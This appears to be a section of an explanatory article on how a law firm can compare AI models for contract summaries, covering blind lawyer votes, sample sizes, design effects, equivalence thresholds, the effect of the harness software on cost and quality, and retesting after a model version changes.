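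### A blind comparison by the firm's lawyers

By now the firm should have two finalists that make few checkable errors. It still doesn't know which summaries its lawyers would find clearer and more useful, and a blind in-house comparison can answer that:

1. Someone who won't vote draws recent contracts at random, in the same mix of leases, loans and supply agreements as the firm's real work.
2. Both models summarise each contract under the same instructions, with a limit of one page.
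3. A program removes anything that names the model and puts both summaries in the same plain layout.
4. The program shuffles the contracts and decides at random which summary appears on the left.
5. Each lawyer picks the summary they would rather work from, or chooses "tie" or "both unusable".
6. Three lawyers judge each contract without discussing it.
7. Other lawyers, who haven't seen the votes, check summaries against the contracts for errors.

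The page limit and plain layout keep length and formatting from deciding the vote. The firm can also slip in a few pairs in which both summaries come from the same model. If the lawyers rarely call those pairs ties, many of their other choices are probably arbitrary too.

The firm needs the separate error audit because a lawyer can compare two one-page summaries in three minutes but can't read a 40-page contract in that time. Rare errors would also have little effect on the vote, even if the lawyers caught every one. Suppose model A invents a clause in 4% of its summaries and model B in 1%. In 190 comparisons, about eight of A's summaries and two of B's would contain an invented clause. These would affect only about ten votes, and A could easily win by writing more clearly. The lawyers would probably miss some of these errors, since Arena's voters sometimes preferred the wrong answer even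 in maths.

A buyer would need about 425 contracts to show reliably that A invents more clauses than B, which is too many for most firms to check by hand. The program from the previous step should therefore do most of the counting. Lawyers can review the summaries it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. If they find no serious errors in a random sample of 100, the true rate of serious errors among the passed summaries could still be as high as 3%.

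### How many votes the firm needs

The number of votes depends on how small a preference the firm wants to detect. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If lawyers choose the better model in a share p of the votes that aren't ties, the firm needs about this many of those decisive votes:

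n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True preference | Equivalent gap in Arena score | Decisive votes needed | Time at three minutes a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 70 points | about 190 | 10 hours |
| 55:45 | 35 points | about 780 | 39 hours |
| 52.9:47.1 | 20 points | about 2,400 | 120 hours |

Arena's top ten models are so close that ten hours of voting by the firm's lawyers would usually fail to separate any two of them, if the lawyers voted like Arena's visitors. But gaps can be much larger on specialised work. About 85 decisive votes would be enough to detect a 65:35 preference, like the one for Claude Opus 4.5 over Grok 4.1 on expert prompts.

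Ties make the test longer. Of the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, 27.5% were "tie" or "both are bad". At that rate, the firm would need about 260 comparisons, or 13 hours, to get 190 decisive votes. Frequent ties also mean that a preference for one model matters less in practice. If lawyers call 80% of the pairs ties and split the rest 60:40, they prefer A's summary for 12% of contracts and B's for 8%. The firm could detect that difference with enough votes but would hardly notice it in daily work.

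### Why one lawyer's fiftieth vote counts for less

The table assumes that every vote is independent, but one lawyer's votes are not. A lawyer who likes short sentences will keep voting for the model that writes them, so after a few votes the firm mostly learns more about that lawyer's taste. Statisticians allow for this with a correction called the design effect:

effective votes = total votes / (1 + (votes per lawyer − 1) × correlation)

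The correlation measures how alike one lawyer's votes are. Even a value as small as 0.05 means that individual lawyers' rates of preferring A typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points, which seems plausible. The table shows how much information 200 decisive votes provide once this correlation is taken into account.

| Lawyers | Votes each | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 58 |
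| 10 | 20 | 103 |
| 20 | 10 | 138 |
| 40 | 5 | 167 |

Twenty lawyers casting ten votes each therefore provide more than twice as much information as four lawyers casting fifty each, in the same total time. The correction matters only if the firm wants to predict what its other lawyers would prefer. If only four people will use the summaries, only their preferences matter.

Votes on the same contract aren't independent either, because all three lawyers see the same two summaries. The simplest fix is to count the majority vote as one result per contract. If the lawyers' disagreements were pure chance, a model preferred in 60% of votes would win about 65% of contracts, and the firm would need about 87 contracts and 260 decisive votes. With one lawyer per contract, it would need about 190 contracts and 190 decisive votes. Using three lawyers adds over three hours of voting, but the firm needs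 fewer than half as many contracts and also learns how much its lawyers agree. If they often disagree, it might let each lawyer choose between the two models.

### When the models are equivalent

The firm should decide before the test how many votes to collect. If it checks the result after every 50 votes, up to 200, and stops as soon as one model seems significantly ahead, its risk of picking a winner between two equally good models rises from 5% to about 13%.

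The buyer should also decide how large a preference must be to matter. Suppose its partners agree that a preference weaker than 60:40 isn't worth a higher price. They can treat the models as equivalent if the whole confidence interval for A's share of the decisive votes lies between 40% and 60%. For independent votes, the 95% margin of error is about 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

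| Result | Plausible share for A | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 votes | 28–72% | Too few votes to tell |
| 100 of 200 votes | 43–57% | Equivalent for this purpose |
| 110 of 200 votes | 48–62% | Undecided |
| 125 of 200 votes | 56–69% | Lawyers prefer A |

The first two results are even splits, but only the second is evidence that the models are equivalent. If the firm gets the second result, it can stop voting and choose by error rate first, then by cost. If the result is undecided, the partners have to judge whether a possible advantage for A is worth more hours of lawyers' time.

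### The software around the model

The firm's lawyers will use the model through a harness, the software around it that controls how much of a document the model sees. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of harnesses in coding. *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in each of three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and a simpler one called Pi. All 21 combinations attempted the same 30 tasks from each of two public benchmarks, three times per task. The study calculated every cost from one price list, so that discounts and subscriptions couldn't distort the comparison.

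Success rates barely changed with the harness, but cost differed by a factor of up to five. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.54 per solved task in Claude Code and $0.44 in Pi. Arena gave the study's researchers access to the models, and one of them was on its staff.

Tunguz's results don't rule out an effect of the harness on quality. He tested all 42 comparisons between harnesses and found one significant difference, when chance alone would produce about two. But he points out that with 90 attempts per combination on each benchmark, the study could detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. The sample is too small to rule out smaller differences, as with an even split after 20 votes.

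In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Shandong University researchers Liu and Han (2026) provide stronger evidence. They compared three harnesses and reran the same setups unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. On nearly 500 programming tasks, the most elaborate and the simplest harness had equivalent success rates within a margin of five percentage points, according to Dickson (2026) in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13%, as did rerunning the same harness.

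But the harness OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another. *How good is your harness?* estimates that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. The studies may disagree because a benchmark's results can include poor harnesses, while Pan and colleagues and Liu and Han compared a few established ones.

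An average can also hide opposite effects. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one. The overall scores were about one point apart, but Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on the 61 tasks from software projects and 24 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the result needs to be tested on new data. A law firm that wants to compare leases and loans separately should plan to do so before collecting votes, and collect enough for each.

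Databricks found that the choice of harness could more than double the cost per task without changing quality, mainly because Pi sent the model about a third as much text per turn. The article's opening summary also claims a dramatic effect on quality, but the results don't show one. The findings are not fully independent support for *HarnessTax*, because the computer scientist Matei Zaharia worked on both.

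All of this evidence comes from coding and similar command-line tasks. The harness could matter more for contracts, because the software may convert scanned pages badly or send the model only the passages that seem relevant, leaving out a clause the summary needs. A coding agent can often run a test, notice a problem and look again, but a summariser usually gets no such warning. The firm should therefore run its automated test and blind comparison, and measure the cost, in the software its lawyers will use.

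### When the supplier changes the model

A test result applies to one version of a model, with one set of instructions, in one version of the software. The firm should ask for a dated version that the supplier won't replace without notice, and record which version produced each summary. It should also save the summaries from the original test, because it can't generate more from that version once the supplier withdraws it.

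The firm can repeat the automated test on the same contracts whenever the supplier, instructions or software changes. Some results will change by chance, so it needs to know how many change when it reruns the old setup. Suppose that with 200 contracts, a rerun usually changes about 26 results between pass and fail. If a new version changes 28, with 15 better and 13 worse, the firm has no reason for concern. If it changes 40, with 10 better and 30 worse, the new version is almost certainly worse, because chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

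The lawyers need to vote again only if the error rates have shifted or the summaries read differently. They can then compare old and new summaries of the same contracts in the same blind format. The firm should also keep some contracts out of its routine tests. Each time it changes its instructions to fix a failure on the test contracts, its score on them rises partly because the instructions now suit those contracts. The firm can use the contracts it kept out to check whether summaries of new contracts have also improved.
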